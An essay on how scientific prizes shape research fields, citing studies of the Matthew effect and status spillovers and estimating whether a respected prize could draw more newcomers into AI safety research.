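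Committees often honour people who have already won something. The physicist Robert Millikan collected 16 significant prizes and 20 honorary degrees after his Nobel, according to Popular Science's *The joys and sorrows of the Matthew Effect*. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* recounts that the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman had noticed by 1992 that prizes were multiplying in the United States but the number of winners stayed small. Hinton's three major prizes fit this pattern.

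Merton thought the Matthew effect was useful to science, even if unfair to individuals. Nobody can read everything, and a famous name can draw attention to an unusual discovery that scientists might otherwise miss. This is a reasonable defence when the famous person is right. In AI safety, where leading researchers disagree about basic questions, a famous name could also draw attention to a mistake.

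An honour can hurt people who work on similar problems. Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart, in *Status Spillovers*, followed papers on the same subjects as those of newly appointed Howard Hughes investigators. On average, these papers lost a substantial share of their citations compared with similar papers in other areas. Other scientists seem to have left the subject to the winner and worked on something else. In some cases the losses shrank or turned into gains, depending on scientists' social ties and on how new and prestigious the area was.

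This conflicts with the growth that Jin and colleagues found, though both results could be true. Newcomers may join a topic and cite the winner's papers instead of older related ones. A Howard Hughes appointment also gives the winner resources for future research, which could discourage competitors more than a medal would. We can't assume that everyone in a field benefits when one member wins.

### The 2024 Nobel Prizes

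Nobody can yet repeat the ten-year comparison for the 2024 Nobel Prizes, because it would need data up to 2034. Even then, a fair match for neural networks will be hard to find, because research on them was already booming before the prize and it is difficult to think of another computing topic with a similar history. Jin and colleagues dropped about 4% of their prizewinning topics for lack of suitable matches.

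Protein structure prediction is the more likely of the two to show an effect, because Hassabis and Jumper won for recent work, while Hopfield and Hinton won for work from the 1980s. But both topics had commercial backing and plenty of publicity before the Academy chose them. If a prize increased the number of newcomers by 5%, ordinary changes in company hiring could easily hide the increase. Cooper may be right that the awards made capability research more attractive, but this will be very hard to prove.

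### A fair guess for AI safety

The SafeBench contest for safety benchmarks rewarded recent work, kept to one field and paid money. In the data on scientific prizes, all three features were associated with faster growth in a field. But SafeBench was a single contest, and most of the prizes in that data recur and have had time to build a reputation. The yearly Israeli prize for AI safety papers is more like those prizes. The Future of Life Award has run for longer, but it covers many fields and often honours old work.

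Waiting several years to award a Nobel-style prize for AI safety work would give the judges better evidence, but if the data on science prizes are a good guide, the prize would then attract fewer researchers. A sponsor could give small prizes for new work and keep the main prize for work that has lasted.

A well-run yearly prize that AI researchers respect might bring its field 5% to 15% more newcomers after ten years than it would otherwise have had. This guess assumes that prizes caused between about a seventh and two-fifths of the 37% gap in newcomers. No study gives this range directly, and the losses that Reschke and colleagues found mean the true figure could be zero or negative. An award that few researchers have heard of would probably have no measurable effect.

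If 200 people a year would have entered the field anyway, the prize would by then add 10 to 30 more each year, and somebody would still have to employ them. The prize would also reduce the winners' own output. If three people won each year and each then produced 24% less, as the Fields medallists did, after ten years the field would be losing the output of about seven researchers. The winners would probably be some of the field's best people, so the loss could matter while the field is small. Some might spend the time on a neglected problem, as Smale did.

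A prize could also move people around within AI safety without adding anyone. For example, a prize for detecting deceptive models might draw researchers away from protecting AI agents against hijacking. Jin and colleagues did not test whether prizewinning topics grew at the expense of others. The most valuable newcomers would be people who would otherwise have done capability research.

### More papers and less risk

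Even if a prize attracts researchers, the papers they write may not make AI systems safer. A paper reduces risk only if its method works and developers use it, and many papers will not meet both conditions. Some will repeat existing ideas or make systems more capable. A convincing paper with a hidden error could be worse than no paper if a company relies on it.

Paper counts are also becoming less informative. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to produce 1,601 methods in a single project. If a prize had doubled the number of papers on a subject in 1990, that would have meant many people had spent time on it, but today a few people with a computing budget could produce the same increase.

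The English patent study suggests a better measure. It counted the patents that somebody had paid £50 to renew, since these were more likely to be valuable. For AI safety, one could count the methods that companies still use two years after publication, or the benchmarks that government institutes run on new models. Cybench, one of the SafeBench winners, is one such benchmark. These measures would still miss research that prevents a disaster nobody has seen.

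Sponsors could also test whether their prizes have any effect by copying the agricultural society's rotation. They would publish a fixed order of safety topics several years ahead, then check whether good work on each topic increased when its turn came. The society eventually gave up its rotation after progress on some machines had levelled off, and a writer in its journal complained in 1868 about waiting perhaps two years to announce an improvement. Two years is a very long time in AI, so a safety contest would need a much shorter cycle or a separate prize for urgent work.
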